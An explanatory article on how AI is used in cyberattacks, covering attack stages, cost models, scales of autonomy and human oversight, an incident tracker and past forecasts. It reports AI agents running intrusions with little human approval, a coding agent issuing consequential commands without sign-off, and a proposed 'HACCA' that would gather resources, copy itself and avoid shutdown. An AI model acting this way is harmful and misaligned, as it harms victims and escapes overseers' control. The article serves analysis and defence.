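# AI in cyberattacks: assisted attacks, autonomous attacking agents and the limits of foresight

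## How a cyberattack proceeds and where AI enters it

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter a computer system without permission, steal or alter its data, or stop it from working. Criminals do it for money, intelligence services for secrets, activists for a cause, and some people because they enjoy the challenge. Attackers now use artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Some ask it for a piece of code or a convincing email and decide for themselves what to do with the answer. Others give it a goal and let it carry out part or all of the attack.

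Two questions come up in most writing on AI in cyberattacks. The first is how much of an attack the AI runs and how much people still run. The second is how much of what is coming defenders can identify in advance from the techniques, AI abilities and motives they already know about. Answering them requires some background on how attacks worked before AI, because attackers have mostly used AI to speed up or scale up existing methods. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, reached this conclusion in February 2026.

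### Flaws, fixes and malicious software

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A programmer's mistake can create one, and so can an administrator who never changes a default password. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability to cause a malfunction or, in the words of Britain's Ministry of Justice, "to access or modify information without authorisation". The usual remedy for a vulnerability is a patch, a correction that the software's maker publishes and that each user must then install.

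A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the maker has released a fix. The name refers to how many days defenders and developers have known about the flaw, according to the *Rarangi kupu Glossary* of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre. An n-day is a vulnerability that the maker has already disclosed and fixed, but that attackers can still exploit on systems without the update. A zero-day becomes an n-day when the flaw becomes public, according to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* page.

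Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Common cyber attacks* (2016) that zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds. Once other people learn of such a flaw, they build reusable tools to exploit it, sometimes within days, and almost anyone can then mount an attack that only a rich group could afford before.

Many attackers target people rather than software flaws. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get someone to click a link, open a file or give up a password. Malware is software written to do harm, and ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays. The British government surveys companies about all three each year. In its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, 38% of businesses reported phishing in the previous twelve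 months and 1% reported ransomware. The median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0, but a small minority of businesses lost thousands of pounds or more.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with whatever the intruder does there. Security specialists divide it into stages, some more finely than others. The British NCSC uses four stages, the "kill chain" of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin has seven, and ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods from the American non-profit MITRE, lists fourteen. The outline is much the same in all of them.

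A cyberattack starts with choosing a target, though some attackers are barely selective. In an untargeted attack, they send the same message to thousands of people, or scan wide stretches of the internet for machines with a known flaw, and exploit any person or machine that proves vulnerable. In a targeted attack, they pick one organisation, read what its staff post on social media, work out what software it runs and look for a way in. The British NCSC says this groundwork can take months.

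An attacker gets in by reaching and exploiting a weak point, such as an employee who opens a malicious attachment or an internet-facing service with an unpatched vulnerability. Attackers of all skill levels usually try ready-made tools first, because enough organisations neglect basic security for those tools to work.

The first machine the attackers enter may hold nothing they want, so they look around the network, collect passwords and take over more accounts, trying not to set off any alarms. An administrator's account is especially valuable because it gives them access to much of the rest of the network. They also set up another way back in, in case someone closes the first one.

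The intruders then pursue their goal. Spies copy documents out of the network, which specialists call exfiltration. Criminals may also copy data, redirect payments, or encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. Saboteurs delete data. Some intruders erase the traces of their attack, and others sell their access to another group.

An intrusion seldom follows this list in order. The attacker has to survey each new machine, and when an attempt fails, goes back a step and tries another route. This backtracking requires most of the judgement and is hard to script in advance.

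### Which stages cost the most work

For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose thirteen famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage, the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how much work a moderately skilled Google specialist would need to repeat each stage of each attack without AI. The researchers converted days of work into money at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least a tenth of the total.

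| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of resources | Attacks (of 13) in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the exploit or malware | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a vulnerability to get in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
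| Command and control | Directs the captured machines from outside | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys | 18% | 5 |

More than half of the effort went into preparation, before any contact with the victim. The last stage's share depends heavily on one case, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020, and falls to 11% without it.

These are estimates by a handful of people at one company, and six of the thirteen attacks had only one full estimate, which a second expert then commented on. The bigger limitation is that all thirteen attacks were exceptional, and several needed purpose-built tools. A criminal who uses ready-made malware has much less to prepare, and more of the work lies in running the business. Groups like Conti, a ransomware group, pay for each worker they add, much as any company does. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of Conti's leaked records,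 describes managers and human-resources staff who recruited through Russian-language freelance job sites and specialised universities. Some of the workers did not know their employer's name or what it really did.

Cheaper labour changes which victims are worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2012 analysis by Herley, who concluded that attackers rationally pick targets where a successful exploit is very likely to make money. In a simple model, an attack is worth making when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the payoff and *C* the cost. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of yielding $20,000. The attempt is worth $1,000 on average, which doesn't justify a week of skilled work. If AI cuts the work to an hour, the firm and thousands like it become reasonable targets.

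Rodriguez and colleagues make a general version of this argument, which they call "cost collapse". They think the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make the slow, expensive or difficult stages of an attack faster, cheaper or easier. Those stages used to limit complex attacks to well-funded groups. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take an expert months. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), from the US Congressional Research Service (CRS), similarly lists analysing a target's systems, writing exploit code and searching large amounts of stolen data as tasks that have normally needed teams of skilled hackers.

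AI lowers the cost of an attack (*C*) and may raise its chance of success (*p*), but it does much less to increase what a successful attack is worth (*V*). Attackers still have to turn access into money by negotiating a ransom or finding a buyer for the data. Where that is the hard part, cheaper hacking helps them less.

Attackers appear to try to use AI at every stage of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks that Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. People had asked for help researching published vulnerabilities, writing scripts, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and picking out sensitive documents from large stores of files. The catalogue records what people tried, and a good deal of it did not work.

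### From language model to agent

Most of those requests went to language models. A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With further training it can answer questions, follow instructions and write computer code. On its own it only produces output, so if it writes a program, a person has to run that program and give the model any error message.

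An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, names three additions to the model that matter for security. The agent can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can plan and keep a memory, which lets it break a goal into steps and track which ones it has tried. Its actions also affect real systems and accounts.

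These work together in a loop, and an agent's performance is limited by how well it interprets the result of each step. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, a controlling program gave the model a task description. The model replied with a command, the controller ran it in a closed test environment and returned the result, and the model used that result to choose its next command. This continued until the model solved the task or used up its 30 turns. The model, an early-2025 version of Google's Gemini that newer systems have long since surpassed, often got stuck trying one small variation after another.

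Attackers used automation before AI agents existed. Scanning tools and self-spreading malware carry out predefined steps without a person, but someone has to rewrite those steps when they stop working. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) distinguishes agents from these tools by their ability to revise their own actions as results come in. An agent can therefore do some of the backtracking that used to need a human. How much it does varies a great deal, and the definition that CRS borrows from IBM requires only "limited supervision".

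### Where the evidence comes from

Hardly anyone sees a whole attack and then publishes a full account of it. The public relies on several kinds of source, each of which either misses part of what happened or comes from someone with a stake in how it is described.

Only AI companies can see what users ask of their models. They see far less of what happens to the victim, and they see nothing when attackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. They also benefit from reporting foiled attacks, because such reports advertise both a powerful model and a watchful company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said AI had done most of the work in a spying campaign, but CRS noted that some researchers doubted the campaign had been as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic described.

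Security firms know the victim's side well because they investigate break-ins for their clients, but they also sell defences. *A tale of two cybers* (2020) compared their public reports with those of independent research centres and found that the firms neglected attacks on civil society groups, which cannot afford their services. It concludes that such reporting "functions as much as advertising as intelligence". Firms look at only some threats and publish on only some of those, giving priority to prominent victims.

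*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) tied about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Two of its four authors worked for the security company Safe Security and two for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Security researchers found no evidence in the paper for this claim, and MIT Sloan withdrew the paper, as TechRadar reported in *Well, that is awkward*. The school promised a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The 80% figure is easy to repeat, and readers who see it quoted elsewhere may not know that the paper was withdrawn.

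Governments have less to sell than security firms do, and official surveys reach ordinary businesses that no security firm would write about. But DSIT and the Home Office warn that their survey covers only attacks that organisations noticed and were willing to admit. Of the British businesses that noticed an attack, only 40% reported their most disruptive case to anyone outside the organisation. Skilled intruders try not to be noticed, so the survey probably misses skilled attacks more often than clumsy ones. Governments also announce individual cases. In November 2026, Switzerland announced five attacks that used AI agents, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). But governments choose which cases to announce, and the New Zealand NCSC describes naming the source of an intrusion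 as a tool that governments and companies use mainly to uphold norms of state behaviour.

None of these sources reliably shows what AI caused. If reported attacks rise in a year when attackers adopt AI, AI may be responsible, or defenders may have become better at detecting attacks. Bengio and colleagues consider this one of the main gaps in the evidence.

Laboratory tests avoid that problem, because the researchers know exactly what the AI did. In some tests the model solves puzzles to find a hidden piece of text, and others use a cyber range, an isolated imitation of a real network. The results can overstate a model's ability if it saw the answers in training, or if the test lets it read source code that a real attacker would never see. They can also understate its ability if it fails at a step that a human partner could quickly have helped it through, or if the testers did not bring out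 its full ability. Most tests measure single skills, and a high score on one stage is weak evidence that a system could manage the whole sequence.

Forecasts rely on all the other kinds of evidence and inherit their faults. Koch, for example, projects the years 2026 to 2028 from government assessments, industry reports and academic tests, so any exaggeration in a vendor's figures can distort the projection. The evidence can also go out of date within months. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. By 16 November, Google was attributing a "fully automated" attack to Russian-speaking hackers, as Otto reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

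## What makes an attack assisted, automated or autonomous

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) explains from a roboticist's perspective how automation differs from autonomy. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without a person, like an assembly-line robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system observes its surroundings, reasons about what it is unsure of, and changes its actions to reach a goal in situations nobody programmed it for. A system can therefore run unattended without being autonomous. Google described the Russian-speaking hackers' attack as "fully automated", which in robotics is a weaker claim than "autonomous", so the description leaves open how much their system, called exploit_agent, worked out for itself.

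Attacks that involve AI range from assisted to autonomous. In an AI-assisted attack, people direct the work and AI does or speeds up individual tasks, such as translating a message or writing a script. In a semi-autonomous attack, AI does most of the work, but people still make some of the decisions it depends on. Once someone starts an autonomous attack, it runs from entry to result without human decisions and adapts to what it encounters. To place an attack on this range, an investigator has to find its decision points, when the operation waited for a person to choose or approve something.

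Knowing that the attackers used an "agent" doesn't help much to classify the attack. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the word. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. People use the word both for a program that calls a single tool and for one that pursues a long-term goal by itself, and attacks using these two kinds of program would look very different.

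### Five questions in one word

The word "autonomous" covers at least five separate questions, and an attack can depend on people in some of these respects but not others.

- Who sets the aim and picks the target? Someone usually has to want the data, the money or the damage, and decide whom to attack.
- Who chooses the steps? This includes the plan at the start and every change of plan after it.
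- Who carries the steps out? Automation concerns only this question.
- Who handles the unexpected? Passwords fail, machines run different software from what the attacker assumed, and defenders sometimes notice.
- Who keeps the operation supplied and running? Attackers need servers, accounts, money and, if they use AI, access to a model.

AI systems have been weakest at handling the unexpected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed the limits of autonomous attacks, as of February, to AI systems being unreliable over long sequences of actions, though they could already do many of the individual tasks. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's state and failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

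The questions about aims and supplies are easy to overlook because the people who handle them may never appear in the records of an attack. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, is a harmless example of how people can be hidden in this way. It opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) notes that about 17,000 people were behind those accounts, with an average of nearly ninety agents each. An observer who saw only the posts could not have told how many people were involved or what they wanted.

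### Two worms and an email

Attacks that run without human direction are much older than language models. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, and the best-known early example is the Morris worm. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on 2 November 1988. Without further direction from anyone, it infected thousands of computers within a day, roughly a tenth of all those on the internet.

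The worm had a fixed set of ways to get into a machine and tried them in turn. Another fixed rule caused its most famous failing. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris made it ignore the answer one time in seven, in case administrators tried to fake it. That was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until the machines barely ran. A human intruder would have seen this and stopped, but the worm could not change the number.

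NotPetya caused far more damage in June 2017. Its makers, whom the US government identified as the Russian military, chose Ukraine as the place to start and sent it in through an update to accounting software. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It then spread by itself through company networks to whatever it could reach, hitting firms around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and businesses in Russia. The malware had no plan and no way to judge whether a given victim served its makers' purpose.

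Both worms ran from entry to result with no human decision, so a definition based only on human involvement would date the first autonomous attack to 1988 or earlier. But the definition also requires adaptation, and the worms don't meet that requirement. Adaptation is hard to judge, because a worm that tries one way in, fails and tries another is responding to its surroundings in a limited sense, and a programmer can keep adding such branches. Mayoral-Vilches draws the line at "intelligent adaptation", which is imprecise. A workable test is whether the system did something useful that its author had not written down. The Morris worm fails this test, while an agent that reads an unfamiliar error message and writes a new command in response passes it.

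A chatbot that drafts one phishing email is the opposite case. The model may write the whole email, with a good deal of freedom over the wording. But a person picked the victim, asked for the email, decided whether it was good enough, sent it and dealt with the reply, so the attack is AI-assisted. If the person used a script to send the same email to ten thousand addresses, the attack would become more automated but no more autonomous.

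### Scales of autonomy and the veto rule

For decades, engineers have ranked machines by how independently they operate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The best-known descendant is the engineering body SAE's scale of driving automation, which Mayoral-Vilches adapted to computer security.

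| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | A person does everything unaided, which is impossible in practice |
| 1 | Manual | Tools run commands, and a person makes every decision |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | A large language model suggests plans and writes code, and a person carries them out |
| 3 | Semi-automated | AI runs complete attack sequences in well-defined situations, and a person handles the odd cases and checks the results |
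| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | AI plans, scans, exploits and proposes fixes, with a person overseeing it |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI handles every task in all conditions with no person involved |

In 2025 he considered Level 5 an aspiration that might stay theoretical, and placed the most advanced systems at Levels 3 and 4. These included his own team's system, which he presented as working towards Level 4. He acknowledged its limits and described it as semi-autonomous in practice.

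The scale fits attacks awkwardly because he wrote it for security testing, in which the people who find a flaw also help to fix it. Attackers have no reason to fix flaws, but in his table of abilities, fixing is the only thing that separates Level 3 from Level 4, and Levels 4 and 5 have identical entries. Without fixing, the top three levels differ only in how much human oversight remains and how wide a range of conditions the system can handle. "All conditions" is also a standard that no human hacker meets, since even skilled intruders, whom we consider autonomous, sometimes get stuck and give up.

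His most contested claim is that human vetoes limit how autonomous a system can be. If a person must click to let the system continue, he rates it at Level 3 at most. If a person can veto its actions at any point, even by reviewing them later, he rules out Level 5, because the person is then part of how the system decides.

Mayoral-Vilches applies this to XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). XBOW reached the top of a leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Its makers called it "fully autonomous" and said it needed no human input. They also acknowledged that their security team had reviewed its reports before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. By then the system had produced 1,060 findings. He concludes from this review that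 people were involved all along.

His complaint about the marketing is fair. But people reviewed the flaws after XBOW had found them and before anyone else saw them, and its makers said they did this because of the platform's policy. A criminal has no such policy to follow, so the review doesn't show whether the system could have carried out an attack without people. His stronger point is that people had designed the system, built in its tools and guided how it made decisions. That help came before the attack, though, and any attacking system will have had some.

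Much of the disagreement about human oversight comes from treating different kinds of supervision as one. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) distinguishes three. A person *in the loop* approves each action before the machine takes it. A person *on the loop* sets limits, watches the machine work within them and can stop it at any moment. With the person *out of the loop*, the machine acts and people find out afterwards, if at all. These arrangements are L2, L3 and L4 on Ghanem's five-level scale, which starts at L0.

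*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, instead names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can read the agent's activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. Even the highest level therefore gives the user a veto, which Mayoral-Vilches rules out.

| Arrangement | Mayoral-Vilches (0–5) | Ghanem (L0–L4) | Feng and colleagues (L1–L5) |
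|---|---|---|---|
| AI must wait for approval before risky actions | 3 at most | L2 for those actions | L4 |
| AI acts within set limits while a person watches and can stop it | 4 at most | L3 | L5 |
| AI acts and people learn of it later | 5 only if it copes with every task in all conditions | L4 | L5 |

Whether an attack counts as autonomous should depend much more on whether it has to wait for human approval than on whether someone could stop it. Whoever rents the server can nearly always shut the attack down, so almost no attack would count as autonomous if that ability ruled it out. A human decision is part of the attack when the operation stops until someone approves the next move, but not when a person watches and never uses the chance to interrupt.

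Approval can also be a formality. Ghanem argues that a reviewer who lacks the competence, time or information to judge an action provides no oversight, and proposes treating it as a warning sign when a reviewer never overrules a machine known to make mistakes. An attacker who approves every request without reading it delays the attack but contributes very little judgement, though an investigator would probably still record a human decision.

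It also matters whether a scale measures what a system can do or what it did. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for companies that use AI agents, rates an agent's ability separately from the freedom it is allowed. Attackers can also closely supervise a very able agent or let a poor one run unsupervised. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the boundary between AI-assisted operations and autonomous capability is blurring, and cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model generally. That decision is evidence about ability, but it doesn't show how much freedom attackers were giving their agents at the time.

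For individual cases, a record of what happened is more useful. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) classifies incidents by the authority the system exercised at the time, not by what its maker advertised. Some of its ratings look odd beside the other scales. It rates a 2022 posting bot called Remoteli as fully autonomous because the bot chose and published text in a continuous loop with nobody checking. The high rating reflects the bot's autonomy, which is separate from skill. The registry rates a coding agent from the company Replit as only semi-autonomous because, although the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, it did so within a task that a user had given it. By that rule, most cyberattacks that a person orders would count as semi-autonomous, including any that the person started and then left unattended.

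DARPA, the American military's research agency, banned human interaction in its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge while the competing systems searched software for flaws and tried to fix them. Ghanem reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, along with 18 that nobody had known about. The systems chose their own steps, carried them out and dealt with what went wrong. But the organisers had set the aim and selected the software, and nobody was trying to remove the systems.

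### A stricter standard: the HACCA

The strictest of these definitions is that of the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA), a proposed term for an AI system that can run cyber campaigns at the level of top criminal or state groups. It would have to attack well-defended networks for weeks or longer without supervision. It would also have to keep itself running, which includes obtaining computing power and money, coordinating many copies of itself and avoiding shutdown.

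The minimum level of skill comes from a five-grade scale of attackers by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The lowest grade is an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to spend, and the highest is a leading state that can commit up to 1,000 people and $1 billion to a single operation. A HACCA has to match at least the middle grade, which is about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. Conti, the ransomware group with managers and human-resources staff, belongs in that grade.

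A system that broke into a small firm overnight without help would have carried out an autonomous attack, but it would still be far from a HACCA, which the term's proposers tentatively expect between 2028 and 2030. The term describes what a system can do, so an attack by a HACCA would be only semi-autonomous if the intelligence service that owned it insisted on approving every important move.

Putting the cases side by side shows how differently they come out on the five questions.

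| | Chatbot drafts one email | Morris worm and NotPetya | AI agent that needs approvals | HACCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and target | Person | People chose the start, and the spread did the rest | Person | Person, unless its operators lose control |
| Choice of steps | Person | Programmers, in advance | Mostly AI | AI |
| Carrying out | Person, apart from the draft | Program | Mostly AI | AI |
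| The unexpected | Person | Nobody | AI for small problems, person for large ones | AI |
| Supplies | Person | Hardly any needed | Person | AI |

The old worms depended less on outside resources than most AI agents do. A worm was a small program that ran on its victims' machines, so once released it could keep spreading without further support from its makers. An agent built on a large language model needs that model to be running somewhere, either on expensive hardware or through an account that a provider can close. Closing the account can stop some AI attacks, an option defenders didn't have against the Morris worm. This works less well when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

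### Share of the work and share of the decisions

Reports often describe an AI attack by the percentage of the work the AI did. Anthropic, for instance, put this at 80–90% for the spying campaign it reported in 2025, with people involved only at critical decision points. The percentage can be very high while people still control the pace and direction of the attack.

Suppose an attack consists of 1,000 actions. AI takes 990 of them at 2 seconds each, for a total of 33 minutes. The other ten are approvals by a person, and each takes two hours because the person is asleep, busy or checking something. The attack lasts 20 hours and 33 minutes, and the approvals take up 20 of those hours.

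By number of actions, the attack is 99% automated. By time, AI accounts for less than 3% of it. If the attackers remove the approvals and nothing else changes, the speed-up is

(33 + 1,200) / 33 ≈ 37

so the last 1% of the actions was holding the attack to about a thirty-seventh of its possible speed. A better model would hardly have helped. One that worked ten times as fast would save about 30 minutes out of more than 20 hours.

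The speedup depends heavily on how long each approval takes. If each took two minutes, removing all ten would make the attack only 1.6 times as fast. A criminal who watches the screen and approves each request immediately has less to gain from full autonomy than one who runs dozens of attacks and answers requests when there is time.

The person may also be catching mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at each of the ten approvals the AI alone would make a ruinous error one time in ten, and that the person always prevents it. Without the person, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker with thousands of interchangeable targets would still gain from removing the approvals, because attacks would run 37 times as fast and succeed about a third as often, giving roughly thirteen times as many successes per hour. An intelligence service that is targeting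 a single ministry and badly wants to stay hidden would probably keep them. So as AI makes fewer errors, attackers who depend on volume have reason to drop human decisions first, and the most careful groups may be the last to do so.

### One tracker's count

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public tracker that applies a version of these distinctions to reported cases. Daniel Miessler, who writes the security newsletter Unsupervised Learning, built it in the autumn of 2026. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he says that he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI, and that the site has certainly missed some cases and got others wrong.

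On 17 November 2026 the tracker listed 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. In 197 (68%), AI assisted a person. Another 67 (23%) were semi-autonomous, and in 25 (9%) AI ran the attack on its own. The tracker groups the last two categories under the label "AI did attack work", and this group has grown quickly.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
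|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Most attacks under this label are semi-autonomous. Even if all 25 cases of AI acting alone had happened in 2026, they would make up only 14% of that year's reports. In the newsletter, Miessler describes the same category, from a slightly earlier count, as attacks in which AI was "running the attack", so a reader could wrongly conclude that nearly half of the attacks reported in 2026 were autonomous.

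Each entry also has an evidence grade. "Confirmed" means that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator said AI was used and had direct evidence, such as the provider's own records or malware that contacts a language model. The tracker gives this grade to 146 entries. Another 110 are "strong", which means that a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected", which means that the evidence is thin, second-hand or from the attacker.

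The grades cover whether the attackers used AI, not how much of the attack it ran. An entry can therefore be "confirmed" even if the evidence about its decision points is weak. That evidence is often the hardest to get, because the AI provider and the victim's investigators may not know whether someone was approving each step in a private chat. Only 57 of the 289 cases have been reported by two or more independent publishers.

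The tracker's front page carries a warning that its figures count published reports and so show what people noticed and wrote up. Each entry is one operation, whether it had one victim or thirty. The list also covers much more than intrusions, and its earliest entry is a suspected fake kidnapping from April 2023 that used a cloned voice. The tracker counts frauds like this as assisted, so the share of attacks in which AI "did attack work" would rise if people stopped reporting deepfake calls.

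A single announcement can also change a year's total substantially. The five entries for February 2024, almost a fifth of that year's total, are state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI jointly named as having used ChatGPT. Other databases have related problems. MIT's *incident view* of the AI Incident Database depends on reports that people submit, and a language model sorts them into categories.

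Uneven detection could bias the tracker's figures in either direction. According to Otto, Google's threat analysts said the autonomous tools they had seen gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. If that is typical, investigators will catch attacks by agents more often than attacks by careful people who use a chatbot, and the tracker will overstate the agents' share. But investigators may also mistake the work of an agent running on a private open-weight model for a person's.

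Chance cannot explain the rise. If AI "did attack work" in 45% of AI-related attacks in 2024, the probability that a random sample of 27 would include no such attacks is about one in ten million. But published reports are not a random sample. By 2026, an attack run by an agent was much more newsworthy than a well-written phishing email, so the rise may reflect a change in which attacks were reported.

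## Attacks that were forecast: phishing, impersonation, malware and extortion

Many of the attacks on the tracker's list are familiar crimes in which AI has taken over some of the work, and researchers had predicted several of them years earlier. An attack is foreseeable if someone could name its kind in advance from known techniques, AI abilities already shown and known motives. That gives a test with three conditions:

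1. People already carry out the attack.
2. Someone has shown that AI can do the part that costs attackers most.
3. Attackers would gain from the saving.

The first condition excludes attacks that work only in theory. If criminals already make money from fake invoices, then some staff fall for them, some banks let the payments through, and some people will risk prison for the money. A forecaster who predicts a completely new crime has to guess whether victims, banks and criminals would behave in these ways.

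Without the second condition, a prediction about attackers is really a prediction about AI progress. It also matters that AI does the part that takes the most work. Ransom notes are short and criminals can reuse them, so a program that wrote only ransom notes would change very little.

The third condition is needed because attackers often already have a cheaper method. Ordinary software has scanned the internet for unpatched machines for decades, and using a language model instead may only make the scanning slower and more expensive.

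An attack that meets all three conditions will probably happen, but the test does not predict its date, victim or scale. The test is also much easier to apply in hindsight, so it helps to read what forecasters wrote at the time.

### Three forecasts and how they did

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, by early 2023. They knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Their scenarios for computer crime included phishing messages that software builds from a victim's online profile, imitated voices, programs that pick victims by wealth and willingness to pay, and automated conversations with ransomware victims. They argued mainly on economic grounds that AI would weaken the trade-off attackers faced between sending many generic messages and a few good ones.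 They offered the scenarios as illustrations and said that some might never happen, so scoring them as firm predictions is a little harsh.

*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2021) listed 33 ways AI could help someone attack an organisation and reported how experts ranked them. Academics put fooling fingerprint and face checks first, while people in industry put reverse engineering first, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. Both groups put impersonation second. For the next few years, Mirsky and colleagues expected more phishing calls with deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video made with AI). They expected AI to help mainly at the start and end of an attack, and did not expect software that could find its own way around a company's network. The revised version was published in 2023, but its manuscript is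 dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 35 experts ranked social engineering, the manipulation of people, as the top threat.

The British NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, called it highly likely that AI would improve existing attack methods rather than create new ones, and almost certain that attackers would exploit the AI systems that organisations were installing. It called fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely in the period to 2027.

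| Forecast | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Imitated voices | On time, with a reported case in 2019 |
| 2018 | Automatically tailored phishing | True, but mostly after the five years were up |
| 2018 | Software picks victims by willingness to pay | Partly true and late: in 2025 AI set ransoms after the break-in |
| 2018 | Ransomware that keeps adding newly found exploits infects hundreds of millions of devices | Has not come |
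| 2021 | More deepfake phishing calls | True |
| 2021 | AI helps mainly at the start and end of attacks | Right about the start, much less so about the end |
| 2021 | No software that finds its own way around complex networks soon | Right for about four years |
| 2025 | Better versions of existing methods, few new ones | True so far |
| 2025 | Attackers exploit victims' AI systems | True |
| 2025 | Only highly capable states get the full benefit in advanced operations | Doubtful |
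| 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | Depends on what counts as advanced |

Forecasters and the survey respondents they cited predicted the kinds of attack better than the dates. Brundage and colleagues cite a poll of visitors to Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% expected attackers to use AI within a year. In 2020 the research company Forrester asked 102 cybersecurity organisations a similar question, and 49% expected it within a year, as Mirsky and colleagues reported. The tracker lists five cases for all of 2023.

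Mirsky and colleagues gave two reasons for not expecting self-directed attacks. One was that AI could not yet learn effectively on its own. The other was that deep-learning models were large, so defenders would notice an attacker moving one into their network or running it there. Attackers have got around the second problem by running the model on an AI company's servers or a rented server, so that only its commands reach the victim.

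The 2025 assessment was easier to make because attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims, write basic malware and process stolen data. Much of it projects existing trends two years ahead. It predicted wider use of AI among criminals. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, has since said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

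The NCSC's claim about who would benefit has held up worst. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a single French-speaking activist who used Claude against 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and breached at least 14 of them. Anthropic concluded that the main difference between state groups and everyone else is now intent rather than sophistication. The report describes Anthropic's most notable cases, not typical ones. The NCSC could also defend its sentence because "full potential" is vague, but anyone who relied on that sentence for planning would have underestimated lone attackers.

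The prediction that attackers would target AI systems was largely correct. According to Anthropic, one Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Other attackers stole victims' AI access keys, the codes that let a program use a paid model, and used them to run further attacks at the victims' expense. This would have passed the test too, because thieves have long used other people's computing power and access to a good model is expensive.

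The analysts called full automation "unlikely", which in British intelligence assessments means a probability of roughly 25–35%. Google's "fully automated" attack would therefore not prove them wrong, even if everyone agreed that it was advanced.

### Tailored phishing

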